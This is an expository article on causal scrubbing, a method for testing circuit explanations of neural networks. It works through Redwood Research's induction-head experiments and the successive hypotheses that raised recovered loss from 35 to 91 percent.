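# Causal scrubbing and the incompleteness of circuit explanations: the induction and parenthesis tests

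## How causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a neural network

Causal scrubbing is a method for testing explanations of how a neural network produces a particular behaviour. The network learns its behaviour from data, so nobody has a written record of the procedure it follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to infer that procedure from the network's internal numbers. They usually present the result as a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they think carries out one behaviour. Causal scrubbing measures how much of the behaviour a proposed circuit accounts for.

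Causal scrubbing relies on the fact that any such explanation implies that some of the network's internal values do not matter, or matter in only one respect. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), a later study of how researchers score circuits, gives the example of a component that supposedly detects whether the input is even. If the component does nothing else, replacing its value on one even input with its value on another should not change the output. Causal scrubbing makes these replacements throughout the network in a single run, wherever the explanation permits them, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

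The method comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, a post that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published on the AI Alignment Forum on 3 December 2022. The researchers used it to test explanations of two small networks. The standard explanation of how one network uses components called induction heads to continue repeated text preserved 35 percent of those heads' contribution. A detailed explanation of how the other network decides whether parentheses balance scored 72 percent on a more lenient scale.

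Before causal scrubbing, researchers had mostly judged explanations case by case. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues argued in the Transformer Circuits Thread that induction heads give language models much of their ability to learn from earlier text. They offered six lines of evidence, one of which was that the heads form during the same short phase of training in which most of that ability appears. Other groups used ablation, in which they removed a component and measured the change in performance. *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes this as a common way to measure a component's importance. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the Redwood post, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues pointed out that ablation can show that a component matters but does not usually show what information it carries. Readers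 also had to understand both the network and the explanation in depth to judge the evidence. Chan and colleagues wanted something closer to property-based testing in software, where a program generates many inputs and automatically checks that a stated property holds.

A formal approach called causal abstraction already existed. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes how researchers used it from 2020 onwards to test explanations of networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and later of networks for vision tasks. Causal scrubbing closely resembles causal abstraction, but the two methods compare different things at the end.

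### The parts of a transformer

Both networks Redwood tested are small transformers, the same type of network as today's large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. Redwood's language model, for example, receives "Dursley" as the three tokens " D", "urs" and "ley". The network converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding.

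Each position in the sequence has a residual stream, a running sum that starts as the embedding and to which each component adds its output. Later components take their input from the stream, so a component can in principle use the output of any component in any earlier layer. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can split it into terms, one per component, and replace a single term while leaving the others alone.

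Attention heads move information between positions. At each position a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To settle how much position *i* draws on position *j*, the head multiplies the query at *i* with the key at *j* (a dot product), and then rescales the results for all *j* into positive weights that add up to 1. It forms the weighted sum of the values, passes this through one more matrix, and adds the outcome to the stream at position *i*:

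output at *i* = W × (sum over *j* of weight(*i*, *j*) × value(*j*))

Queries and keys determine which positions a head attends to, and values determine what it copies from them. In a language model, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Researchers call the table of attention weights the head's attention pattern. They number layers, and the heads within each layer, from zero, so "1.5" means layer 1, head 5. A head in layer 1 can form its query from one part of layer 0's output and its key from another, so an explanation has to cover the query, key and value inputs separately.

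The remaining components are multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An MLP layer processes each position separately, passing the stream through a set of simple nonlinear units called neurons. Redwood's language model has no MLP layers, only two layers of eight attention heads. An "activation" is any intermediate value, whether it comes from a head, a neuron or a whole layer.

The network turns its final residual stream into probabilities, over possible next tokens in a language model or over "balanced" and "unbalanced" in the parenthesis checker. The usual measure of its performance is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and confident mistakes produce high losses. The loss is about 0.01 when the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, 0.69 when it gives 0.5, and 4.6 when it gives 0.01.

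### What counts as a hypothesis

Before causal scrubbing can test an explanation written in prose, researchers have to restate it in a fixed form that Redwood Research defined.

They start from a dataset and a function *f* whose average over the dataset they want to explain. In most cases *f* contains both the network and the loss, so that *f*(*x*) is the loss on input *x* and the thing to explain is why the average loss is as low as it is. A hypothesis about *f* is then a triple (*G*, *I*, *c*):

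- *G* is a computational graph of the network. Its nodes are computations, and its edges show which results feed into which computations. Running *G* must give the same result as *f* on every input.
- *I* is the interpretation, a second and usually much simpler graph. Its nodes compute things that a person can understand, such as "the first number is greater than 3".
- *c* is a map that pairs each node of *I* with a node of *G*. Different nodes of *I* go to different nodes of *G*, every edge in *I* must correspond to an edge in *G*, and the input and output of *I* go to the input and output of *G*.

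Under the hypothesis, nodes of *G* with no partner in *I* do not matter for the behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, defines a hypothesis as the same triple.

The paper illustrates this with a toy network whose input is three numbers and a label that is either True or False. Three components, A, B and C, each read all three numbers. A fourth component, D, reads the outputs of A, B and C, and the loss compares D's output with the label. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B checks whether the second number does, and D computes the OR of the two, which is true if at least one check succeeds. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number do not matter. The interpretation graph represents A, B and D as the nodes A′, B′ and D′.

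The map *c* only pairs A′ with A, so researchers do not have to know which activation of A stands for "yes" and which for "no". If the pairing is correct, A's activation on one input should be an acceptable substitute for its activation on any other input with the same value at A′. The method tests this consequence, which is weaker than the claim that A represents the check on the first number. Chan and colleagues considered the test strong enough to be meaningful for the hypotheses that interested them, but conceded that it would not eliminate every incorrect one.

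Researchers can draw *G* as any graph that computes the same function as the network on every input, and they often redraw it to make their claims expressible. They may merge several components into one node, duplicate a component whose output serves two purposes, or split an activation into two terms. For example, if they believe that a simple formula φ captures what a component computes, they can write the component's output as φ plus an error term, which is the actual output minus φ. They can then claim that only φ matters, and the test can replace the error term with one from another input. If φ is a poor approximation, this replacement will hurt the network's performance. The same method works for a claim that only one direction within an activation carries the feature of interest. Chan and colleagues remarked that these rewrites look innocuous but cause one of the biggest theoretical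 problems with the approach.

Hypotheses also differ in how much they claim. An interpretation with a single node that computes the whole function from input to output makes no claim about the network's internals, whereas one that breaks the same function into three nodes makes claims about three activations. The second is more specific and permits more replacements, so it has a harder test to pass. Redwood's researchers preferred specific explanations, other things being equal, but did not try to define how much specificity is worth.

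### The algorithm

Chan and colleagues describe a hypothesis as a list of forbidden interventions. The experimenter may make any intervention not on the list, and the causal scrubbing algorithm makes as many of these as it can, working backwards from the network's output.

1. Draw a reference input *x* at random from the dataset, and begin at the output node.
2. Take each node of *G* that feeds directly into the current node. If it has a partner in *I*, draw a new input *x*′ at random from all the inputs on which that partner has the same value as it has on *x*.
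3. Move back to that feeding node, treat *x*′ as its reference input, and repeat step 2 from there. At an input node, stop and return the reference input itself.
4. For feeding nodes without a partner in *I*, draw one input at random from the entire dataset, with no condition attached, and use the activations that these nodes have on it.
5. Run the current node's own computation on the values collected in this way, and pass the result forwards.

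The network with all these replacements is called the scrubbed model. One pass through the steps gives one value of *f*, so the experimenter repeats them for many reference inputs and averages the results. If the hypothesis is accurate, the scrubbed model's average should be close to the original network's.

Step 3 makes the test stricter than it may look. When the algorithm selects *x*′ for a component, it recursively rebuilds the component's activation from parts computed on other inputs, rather than copying the activation on *x*′. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that the usual tests of circuits disturb everything outside the circuit but leave the circuit itself alone. Causal scrubbing also intervenes on the connections inside the circuit, and therefore on every connection in the network.

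The algorithm also unfolds *G* into a tree, in which every path from the input to the output has its own copy of the input. In an ordinary run, all the later components that use an activation receive the same one, but a hypothesis often permits different replacements for different components. In the toy network, the first number matters to A and not to B, so the test should keep it as it is for A and give B an arbitrary one. No single run of the original graph can do both. In the tree, replacing an activation means replacing all the copies of the input on the branch behind it, which has no effect on any other branch.

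Redwood's code visits the tree's paths one at a time through recursion, so it never builds the tree explicitly. The running time still grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation in the worst case, as the authors confirmed in the discussion under the post. Their most detailed parenthesis hypothesis combined up to 51 different inputs in one run.

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later considered in that discussion whether the group had needed such an elaborate recursion. He thought it had, because the method was meant to give a single number for an entire explanation, and he could not see how to get one without making every intervention at the same time. Testing each claim separately is easier, but a network can tolerate several disturbances individually and still fail when they occur together.

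### One draw, worked through

In this example, the reference input is (5, 6, 7), which is labeled True. Under the hypothesis, A′ is true because 5 exceeds 3, and B′ is true because 6 exceeds 3. D′ is also true. Another input in the dataset, (8, 0, 4), is also labeled True.

Under the hypothesis, A's activation on (8, 0, 4) can replace its activation on (5, 6, 7). The first number exceeds 3 in both inputs, so A′ has the same value, and the difference between 5 and 8 should not matter. The same swap is not allowed for B, because the second number changes from 6 to 0 and B′ changes from true to false. D′ would still be true, since an OR needs only one true part, but whether a swap is allowed depends only on the feature that B supposedly computes, not on later steps.

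Yet B's activation on (8, 0, 4) can enter the computation another way. The algorithm starts at the output, and D′ is true on both inputs, so it may well draw (8, 0, 4) as the new reference input for D. It must then match (8, 0, 4) when it draws inputs for A and B, so A's input needs a first number above 3 and B's needs a second number of 3 or less. Suppose it draws (9, 1, 2) for A and (1, 2, 9) for B. The second and third numbers do not matter to A, so A receives the 9 with two numbers from a random input. B receives the 2, with its first and third numbers from another random input. C runs on a third random input. Little of (5, 6, 7) remains except the label and the fact that the OR of the two checks is true.

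If the hypothesis is right, the network should do about as well on average as before. But if C carries part of the check on the second number, the random replacement at C will give D misleading information on many draws, and the average loss will rise.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proves that although each node of the tree gets its own input, each input taken alone is an ordinary random draw from the dataset. (Picking an input at random, and then picking again among all the inputs that share its value on some feature, gives the same distribution as picking once.) The feature values that arrive together at a node of *I* therefore occur in the same combinations, and equally often, as on real inputs. In the toy case, D′ receives each of the four possible pairs of truth values from A′ and B′ exactly as often as it occurs in the dataset. Apart from this constraint, the inputs are as random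 as possible. They follow the maximum-entropy distribution that satisfies it, which is unique when the set of possible inputs is finite. This breaks any correlations the hypothesis does not name between different parts of the computation.

If an explanation treats four activations as unimportant, one random input can supply all four, or a different input can supply each. The researchers who developed the method consider both to be reasonable experiments that test slightly different hypotheses. Sampling more inputs independently tests a more specific claim because it permits more combinations. By default, as in step 4, they use one random input for all the unimportant nodes that feed into the same important node. They chose not to sample a separate input for every unimportant node, partly because the result would depend on how the graph was drawn. They also wanted the inputs to the tree to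 stay "somewhat reasonable", with some of the correlations that real inputs have, though they were not sure which of these matter.

Causal scrubbing differs from the Stanford group's causal abstraction in its final step. Causal abstraction may insert an activation that should change the output, and then check whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts. Causal scrubbing only makes replacements that should preserve the behaviour, and, as a commenter on Redwood Research's post observed, it never compares the network's output with the interpretation's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest of the formal tests it discusses and causal scrubbing as the most permissive. A low score on causal scrubbing is therefore stronger evidence against an explanation than a low score on a stricter test would be, while a high score is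 weaker evidence for it.

### Why the replacements come from other inputs

Older ablation studies replaced activations with simpler values. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists two common methods. Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of training inputs. Causal scrubbing uses resampling ablation, which inserts the component's activation on another input from the dataset.

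Chan and colleagues defend replacing a component's activations with random ones from the dataset by clarifying what it means to say that the component does not matter. The more sensible reading is that its activations carry no information relevant to the task. If the network made no use of them at all, one could replace them with enormous numbers without any effect, but in practice this would wreck almost any network. The network may still depend on the activations to stay within their usual range or to vary in their usual way. A random activation from the dataset keeps these general properties but removes the connection to the particular input.

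The appendix gives three reasons why zeros and averages are a poor test of that claim. They can push the network into states that don't occur in normal operation. For example, if a component's activations are pairs of numbers that form a ring when plotted on a plane, their average falls in the empty middle, and zero may be just as far from any real activation. Training hasn't constrained what the network does in such states, so it might perform worse or better than it should.

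Mean ablation can also have an arbitrary effect on measured performance. The appendix describes a network that predicts a quantity and contains a component that is irrelevant on the data under study. Setting this component to its mean happens to raise the network's predictions. On inputs where the network tends to guess too high, mean ablation makes the guesses worse, so the component looks useful. On inputs where it tends to guess too low, mean ablation improves the guesses, so the component looks harmful. Both conclusions are wrong, and according to the appendix, using random activations from other inputs instead of the mean avoids both errors.

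The last reason to resample a module's output instead of replacing it with a constant is that the network may depend on how that output varies. In an example from the causal scrubbing paper, a network has three modules and normally uses M1 and M2. It was trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches modules off, so it has learned to use M3 whenever M2 is off, with hardly any loss of performance. If an experimenter sets M2 to zero, the network switches to M3, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that M2 was doing nothing. Resampling instead gives M2 the output it would have on a different input. The network doesn't switch to M3, so performance drops, which shows that the network was relying on M2.

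Trained language models behave in a way related to this last example, which the authors call somewhat unrealistic. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports that when researchers ablate a single attention head, later parts of the network make up for some of the loss, though noisily. Possibly 30 percent of this compensation comes simply from the step that rescales the residual stream, which responds when a term is removed. The drop in performance after an ablation is therefore not a clean measure of how much a component contributed beforehand.

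Resampling can still produce unrealistic states, because a scrubbed run combines activations from many inputs. Each inserted activation is realistic on its own, but real text might never produce the combination. Causal scrubbing avoids drawing every unimportant node independently for the same reason.

### Loss recovered

The scrubbed model has an average loss, and so does the original. The difference between them is hard to judge without a sense of scale, so the authors convert it into a percentage:

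loss recovered = (scrubbed loss − baseline loss) / (original loss − baseline loss) × 100%

A score of 100 percent means that the scrubbed model has the same average loss as the original, and 0 percent means that it does no better than the baseline. The appendix defines the baseline as the loss after shuffling, when each of the network's outputs is scored against the correct label for a randomly chosen input. This corresponds to the hypothesis that the network's inputs and outputs are unrelated. The baseline is easy to beat because a network that is confident about everything has a high loss when scored against the wrong labels, higher than that of a calibrated guess that ignores the input.

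The induction experiments use a different baseline. Redwood's *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests explanations of what two particular heads contribute, so its baseline is the network's loss when those two heads run on unrelated text. That loss was 0.213, and the original network's loss on the same data was 0.160, which leaves a gap of 0.053 for an explanation to recover. A score of 35 percent therefore corresponds to a scrubbed loss of about 0.194.

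The score can fall below 0 percent or rise above 100 percent. If a scrubbed version of this network had a loss of 0.230, worse than the baseline, it would score about −32 percent. With a loss of 0.150, it would score 119 percent, which can happen because some replacements remove things that were hurting the network's performance. The appendix therefore calls the percentage an "arithmetic aid" for comparing losses and warns that it means little as a fraction, so a score of 35 percent does not mean that researchers have understood 35 percent of the mechanism.

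The score also compares averages, not individual outputs. The developers of causal scrubbing considered comparing the full distribution of the network's behaviour before and after scrubbing, but decided against it because an explanation would then also have to account for noise. Their example is a network with random, untrained weights, which does nothing interesting but whose outputs would still need explaining under such a comparison.

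A percentage also has to be read alongside the hypothesis it scores. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters permits no replacements, so it scores 100 percent without explaining anything. The 35 percent from the induction experiment and the 72 percent from the parenthesis experiment can't be compared directly, because they are measured from different baselines.

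## The standard account of induction heads recovered 35 percent

Redwood Research studied induction heads, a type of attention head. If the tokens A B appear and A comes up again, an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described these heads and worked out a mechanism for them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The group extended the work a few months later, and its account became the standard one.

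### The mechanism

Suppose a text reads "Mr. Dursley was the director of a firm called Grunnings", and a few sentences later "Mrs. Durs". The model should predict "ley" after the second "urs". The most useful token to attend to is the first "ley", because it follows "urs". But a head in the first layer can't use that fact, because its key at "ley" comes from the embedding of "ley", which contains no information about the preceding token. An earlier head has to add that information, so ordinary transformers need at least two layers to form induction heads.

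Under the standard account, the two layers divide the work as follows:

1. In layer 0, a previous-token head at the first "ley" attends to the token before it and adds information about "urs" to the residual stream at "ley".
2. In layer 1, the induction head forms its query at the second "urs" from the embedding of "urs". Its key at the first "ley" comes from the information that the previous-token head added there. Both are about "urs", so they match, and the head attends to "ley".
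3. The head's value at "ley" comes from the embedding of "ley". The head copies this to the second "urs", which raises the predicted probability of "ley".

If the current token hasn't occurred before, the head attends to the very first position and contributes almost nothing.

The second step amounts to a shift of the keys by one position. Leaving aside some rescaling, the score that decides how much position *i* attends to position *j* is

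score(*i*, *j*) = e(*i*)ᵀ × M × e(*j* − 1)

where e(*i*) is the embedding of the token at position *i*. The matrix M combines the weights with which the previous-token head copies information and the weights with which the induction head forms queries and keys. A head in the first layer would have e(*j*) in place of e(*j* − 1). If M gives high scores to pairs of identical tokens, the head attends to whatever followed the current token last time.

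This procedure doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, so Elhage and colleagues tried it on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language couldn't help. The heads still attended to the right positions. They also examined the weights. A matrix that matches or copies tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues, which means roughly that groups of tokens raise the scores of the same tokens. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues both in M and in the matrix that turns an attended token into a prediction. Elhage and colleagues considered this good evidence but not proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it should raise.

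### What the papers claimed, and for which models

The 2021 paper covers transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, typically with twelve heads per layer, and analyses one two-layer model in detail. To find which heads work together, it multiplies the matrix each layer 0 head uses to write to the residual stream by the matrices each layer 1 head uses to read from it. A large product suggests that the layer 1 head uses the layer 0 head's output. The paper finds only one layer 0 head that matters in this way, and it affects only the keys of the induction heads.

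A bug in their software had affected this measurement. Chris Olah, a co-author, reported in a correction that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, though the shift by one token remained important. The original text had called this shift the minimal way to build an induction head and noted that other models used more complicated versions.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, extended the claims to 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one earlier and raises that token's probability. In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text. They rated their evidence that induction heads account for most of this improvement as strong and causal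 for small attention-only models, and as medium and correlational for large models.

They were also much more confident about the mechanism in small models. They described the 2021 work as a "near-complete account" of how one- and two-layer attention-only models work, but said they could not yet reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers. Redwood tested a small attention-only model, the kind for which the group had made its strongest claims.

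One of their experiments supports the shifted keys directly. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at one position with the key at the position before:

new key(*j*) = *s* × key(*j*) + (1 − *s*) × key(*j* − 1)

Training sets the number *s*, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. One-layer models with the altered keys show the sudden improvement in in-context learning that deeper models go through early in training, while ordinary one-layer models do not. Access to the previous token's key is therefore enough to produce the improvement, but the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary induction heads also use other information.

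Adam Scherlis, a researcher at Redwood, had meanwhile found induction heads in other two-layer attention-only models and reported his results in a comment published with the 2022 paper. He replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much of the loss from removing the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token recovered 99 percent. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact A B ... A matches recovered about 65 percent, and adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10 percent.

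Scherlis's experiment tests a description of where the heads attend. His rule for the induction head replaces the whole attention pattern, so the result doesn't depend on how the network would have computed that pattern. The causal scrubbing experiments let the network compute its own pattern but restrict the information it can use.

### The test model and its heads

Redwood's model normalises the residual stream before each of its two attention layers. The researchers ran it on 300-token sequences from OpenWebText, a public collection of web page text, using documents held back from training.

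In Redwood's model, as in Anthropic's small models, information about position enters only the queries and keys, not the values. Olsson and colleagues had seen signs of a second induction mechanism in OpenAI's GPT-2. In that mechanism, an earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and copies their positions, and the induction head then attends one position further on. The heads in Redwood's model have no position information to copy, so this mechanism can't explain a low score for the standard account.

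The researchers ran the phrase "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley" through the model and chose heads by looking at their attention patterns. In layer 1, heads 1.5 and 1.6 behaved like induction heads. At the last "urs", for example, head 1.6 attended to the most recent "ley". In layer 0, head 0.0 looked like the previous-token head. It mostly attended to the previous token, but on the word "to" it sometimes attended to the current token, and on "Barcelona" it attended substantially to the start-of-text token.

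### Choosing tokens where induction helps

Induction is useful after some tokens and nearly useless after others. A fragment such as "urs" usually has the same continuation throughout a document, whereas many different words can follow "the". The researchers therefore scored the model only on contexts ending in a token from a selected list.

To compile the list, they compared two simple ways of predicting the next token, neither of which involves the neural network. The first uses bigram statistics, meaning how often B follows A in general. The second adjusts this probability according to what has followed A earlier in the same text. If A has occurred before, let *m* be the number of times B came next and *n* the number of times something else did. The adjusted probability is

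P(B after A) = σ( log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) + β × (*m* − *n*) )

where *p* is the bigram probability, β sets how much weight the earlier occurrences get, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. As an illustration with made-up figures, suppose "ley" follows "urs" 1 percent of the time in general, and β is 1. If "urs" has occurred three times in the text and "ley" followed each time, the predicted probability rises from 1 percent to about 17 percent.

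For each token A, the researchers averaged each method's log loss over the places where A occurs. They put A on the list if the bigram method's average loss was higher by at least a small threshold.

This selection depends only on the last token of the context, not on whether that token occurred earlier in the text or whether repeating the token that followed it then would give the right answer. The test data therefore still include cases in which induction has nothing to copy or would copy the wrong token.

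Restricting the data this way makes the test easier to pass. It is equivalent to using all of the data to test a weaker hypothesis that covers only the tokens on the list. When the researchers scored the model on every token, the same explanations recovered less of the loss. They guessed that other sensible ways of choosing the list would give similar results.

### The baseline

When heads 1.5 and 1.6 run on an unrelated text and the rest of the model still receives the real one, the loss on the selected tokens rises by 0.053. Every percentage in the induction experiments is a share of that increase.

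The percentages therefore measure only the contribution of these two heads. The token embeddings, layer 0 and the other six heads keep their normal route to the output in every experiment, so a model that scores 0 percent still predicts text with a loss of 0.213.

The score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. With a much worse baseline, such as a loss of 3.0, the same scrubbed loss would have counted as almost 99 percent recovered instead of 35 percent.

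The researchers drew one replacement text for each text in the test data and used the same pairs in every experiment. Some replacements happen to hurt the model's performance more than others, and keeping the pairs the same prevents this variation from obscuring differences between hypotheses.

The hypotheses list which connections in the network matter, but not what information passes along them. In the experiments, each listed connection carries everything it would carry on the real text, and all the others carry what they would on the replacement text. The experiments can therefore show, for example, that the queries need more than the token embeddings, but they don't test whether the heads use those embeddings to look for identical tokens.

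### Three claims about the inputs

The researchers split each induction head's calculation into its values, queries and keys, so that each could receive different inputs. They turned the standard account into one claim about each of the three. In each separate test, they restricted one of the three and computed the other two normally, while in the combined test they restricted them all. The losses in the table are calculated from the percentages.

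| Input restricted | What still comes from the real text | Loss recovered | Scrubbed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Token embeddings | 90% | 0.165 |
| Queries | Token embeddings | 51% | 0.186 |
| Keys | The previous token, through head 0.0 | 79% | 0.171 |
| All three | The inputs listed above | 35% | 0.194 |

**Values.** In the standard account, the induction head copies "ley" using only its embedding. But the residual stream at "ley" also contains the output of all eight layer 0 heads. To test whether this output matters for copying, the researchers replaced it with layer 0's output on the other text, but only in the values of heads 1.5 and 1.6, and left the embedding in place. The model recovered 90 percent of the loss, so the claim about copying is close to correct, although some of what the heads copy depends on layer 0's output.

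The claim about **queries** is that the head at the second "urs" needs only the embedding of "urs" to form its query. The researchers made the same kind of replacement, keeping the embeddings and taking layer 0's output from the other text. This recovered only 51 percent, the worst result of the three. The induction heads in this model therefore use something from layer 0 when they form their queries. Interference may also account for part of the drop, because layer 0's output on an unrelated text could make the query match the wrong positions.

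Elhage and colleagues had reported that the queries in the model they analysed made no significant use of layer 0. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues wrote that induction heads find matches mainly through information that earlier heads add to the keys and, to a lesser extent, to the queries. In Redwood's model, however, restricting the queries did more than twice as much damage as restricting the keys.

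**Keys.** The last claim is that the key at "ley" depends only on the output of the previous-token head. The researchers cut off the keys from the other seven layer 0 heads and from the embedding of "ley" itself. Cutting off the embedding follows from the account, since the induction head is supposed to find "ley" by the token before it.

This alone would only test whether the keys depend on head 0.0. The head could also pass on information about the current token or tokens further back, and the test would not detect this. The researchers therefore added two restrictions that require it to act as a previous-token head.

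They first took its attention pattern from the other text. Under the hypothesis, the head attends to the previous token regardless of what the text says, so its pattern on one text should do as well as its pattern on another. They then used a mask, a table of zeros and ones, to separate the previous position from all the others. Only the previous token's contribution came from the real text. The head's output at position *j* became

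output(*j*) = *a*′(*j*, *j* − 1) × *v*(*j* − 1) + sum over all other *k* ≤ *j* of *a*′(*j*, *k*) × *v*′(*k*)

Here *a*′ is the attention weight on the other text, *v* is what the head would copy from a position in the real text, and *v*′ is what it would copy from that position in the other text. Suppose head 0.0 gives the previous position a weight of 0.8 on the other text. The key at "ley" then receives the real "urs" at 0.8 of full strength, mixed with unrelated tokens that share the remaining 0.2. If the head instead attends mostly to the opening marker at that position in the other text, the key receives very little of "urs", and the induction head may not attend to "ley".

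With these restrictions, the model recovered 79 percent. Scherlis's figure of 99 percent for previous-token attention came from a more lenient test. He gave the head a perfect pattern, whereas the causal scrubbing test uses a real pattern from another text, including any places where the head doesn't attend to the previous token. He also let the other layer 0 heads and the embeddings contribute to the keys. Because the experiments and their baselines differ, a head can pass his test as a previous-token head even though the stricter claim about the keys doesn't fully hold.

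### All three together

With all three restrictions in place, the model recovered 35 percent of the heads' contribution. The standard account recovered only about 0.019 of loss, leaving a gap of 0.034 between the scrubbed model and the original.

The combined score is well below any of the separate ones because each restriction removes information that the other two tests left in place. The separate shortfalls are 10, 49 and 21 points. If they added up, the combined score would be 20 percent. If each restriction preserved its own share of whatever the others left, the combined score would be 0.90 × 0.51 × 0.79, or about 36 percent. The measured score of 35 percent is close to this second figure, though this may be a coincidence.

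The researchers concluded that their initial hypothesis was "quite incorrect" for these heads. The score did not greatly surprise them or some of the original authors, whom they had asked to guess it. In a February 2023 note on later research, Olah credited causal scrubbing with describing induction heads more rigorously.

The result concerns how the heads work and does not contradict the evidence that they are important. Olsson and colleagues based their claim of importance in small models mainly on removing whole heads, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 also mattered on the selected tokens in Redwood's baseline experiment. Redwood's researchers thought the two heads probably do some things besides induction. Anything else they do that lowers the loss is included in the 0.053, so even a perfect account of induction might not recover all of it.

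The separate tests show that the account describes fairly well what the heads copy, but leaves out much of the information that determines where they attend. Later versions of the hypothesis that let more of layer 0's output through recovered considerably more of the loss.

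## What the standard account of induction had left out

Starting from the 35 percent result, Redwood's researchers looked for information that the two induction heads needed but the test had removed, restored it, and ran the test again. The table shows the percentage of the heads' contribution that each version recovered. As before, they restricted the queries, keys and values separately and then all together.

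| Hypothesis | What it changes | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| 1 | Adds every layer 0 head's usual attention to the current or previous token | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| 2 | Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| 3 | Lets heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 run normally | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| 4 | Treats 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 as if they attended only to the current token, and restricts 0.0 again | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
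| 5 | Sorts positions into two types for head 0.0 | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

### Several routes for the same token

In the standard account, the query at the second "urs" comes from the embedding of "urs". But attention heads often attend to their own position. A layer 0 head that does this at "urs" adds a transformed version of the "urs" embedding to the residual stream, and the transformation is the same wherever the token occurs. The researchers suspected that the induction heads had learned to use these added terms along with the embedding. The original test had replaced the added terms with ones from an unrelated text, so the query combined the embedding of "urs" with transformed embeddings of other tokens.

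Hypothesis 1 restores the terms without letting the layer 0 heads' attention depend on the real text. The researchers applied the mask from their earlier test of head 0.0 to all eight layer 0 heads. The attention weights came from the other text, and the real text supplied only what each head copies from one position, which was the current token for queries and values and the previous token for keys.

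If a head usually gives its own position a weight of about 0.4, the query receives the "urs" term at about 0.4 of full strength. This preserves the head's usual attention pattern but removes any connection between its attention and the content of the real text.

The joint score rose from 35 to 62 percent, the largest gain of any step, and the score for queries alone rose from 51 to 76 percent. Much of the original shortfall therefore arose because the standard account named the right tokens but left out most of the routes by which information about them reaches the induction heads.

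### Longer matches

The researchers had two ideas about what was still missing. An induction head might attend more strongly when two consecutive tokens match an earlier pair. In the Dursley example, " D" comes before "urs" both times, which is stronger evidence for "ley" than a match on "urs" alone. The head might also copy some tokens more readily than others, in which case its key at "ley" would depend on "ley" itself.

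Hypothesis 2 allows for both ideas. Queries and keys may use the current token and the two before it, so the key at "ley" can contain "ley", "urs" and " D". This raised the joint score to 76 percent. The researchers also tried other sets of positions, and the three-token window was the smallest that captured nearly all of the gain. The score can't show how much each idea contributed, because the window provides the information both need. Scherlis's earlier experiment supports the longer match, since adding two-token matches to his idealised attention pattern had recovered another 10 percent.

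A deeper network can match two tokens with previous-token heads in series. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) describes a transformer in which heads in two successive layers each attend to the previous token. Together they give each position information about the two tokens before it, and a head in a later layer attends to the token that followed the same pair earlier. Redwood's model has only one layer before its induction heads, so it can't do this and needs layer 0 heads that attend further back in a single step.

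In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) examined a Redwood model with the same architecture and head numbers as the one in the causal scrubbing induction test, and apparently the same model. They found that head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports similar heads in masked diffusion models, which fill in missing tokens using the text on both sides. These models have layer 0 heads that attend to the neighbouring tokens and weaker ones that attend two positions away. Including matches at that distance nearly doubled the measured strength of induction.

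### Heads that attend to every copy of a token

The next problem came from how the test treated heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to a lesser extent 0.1. On most of the selected tokens, these heads attend to every occurrence of the current token so far. At the last " Democratic" in one passage, for example, head 0.2 attended to all the copies of " Democratic".

In layer 0, it makes no difference which copy of " Democratic" a head attends to. The heads read only token embeddings, and in this model the values contain no information about position, so each copy supplies the same vector. The head's output is the same as if it had attended only to the current token.

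The head's attention pattern is very different, however, and under hypotheses 1 and 2 that pattern comes from another text. Suppose that in that other text the head spreads its attention over several copies of some other word and gives the current position a weight of only 0.3. The scrubbed query then receives " Democratic" at 0.3 of full strength, with unrelated material making up the rest, whereas in the normal run it would have received " Democratic" at full strength.

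For hypothesis 3, the researchers ran these three heads on the real text, without restrictions, when computing the queries and keys. They did the same for the previous-token head, 0.0, because it sometimes attends elsewhere and an attention pattern from another text adds noise. The joint score rose to 91 percent.

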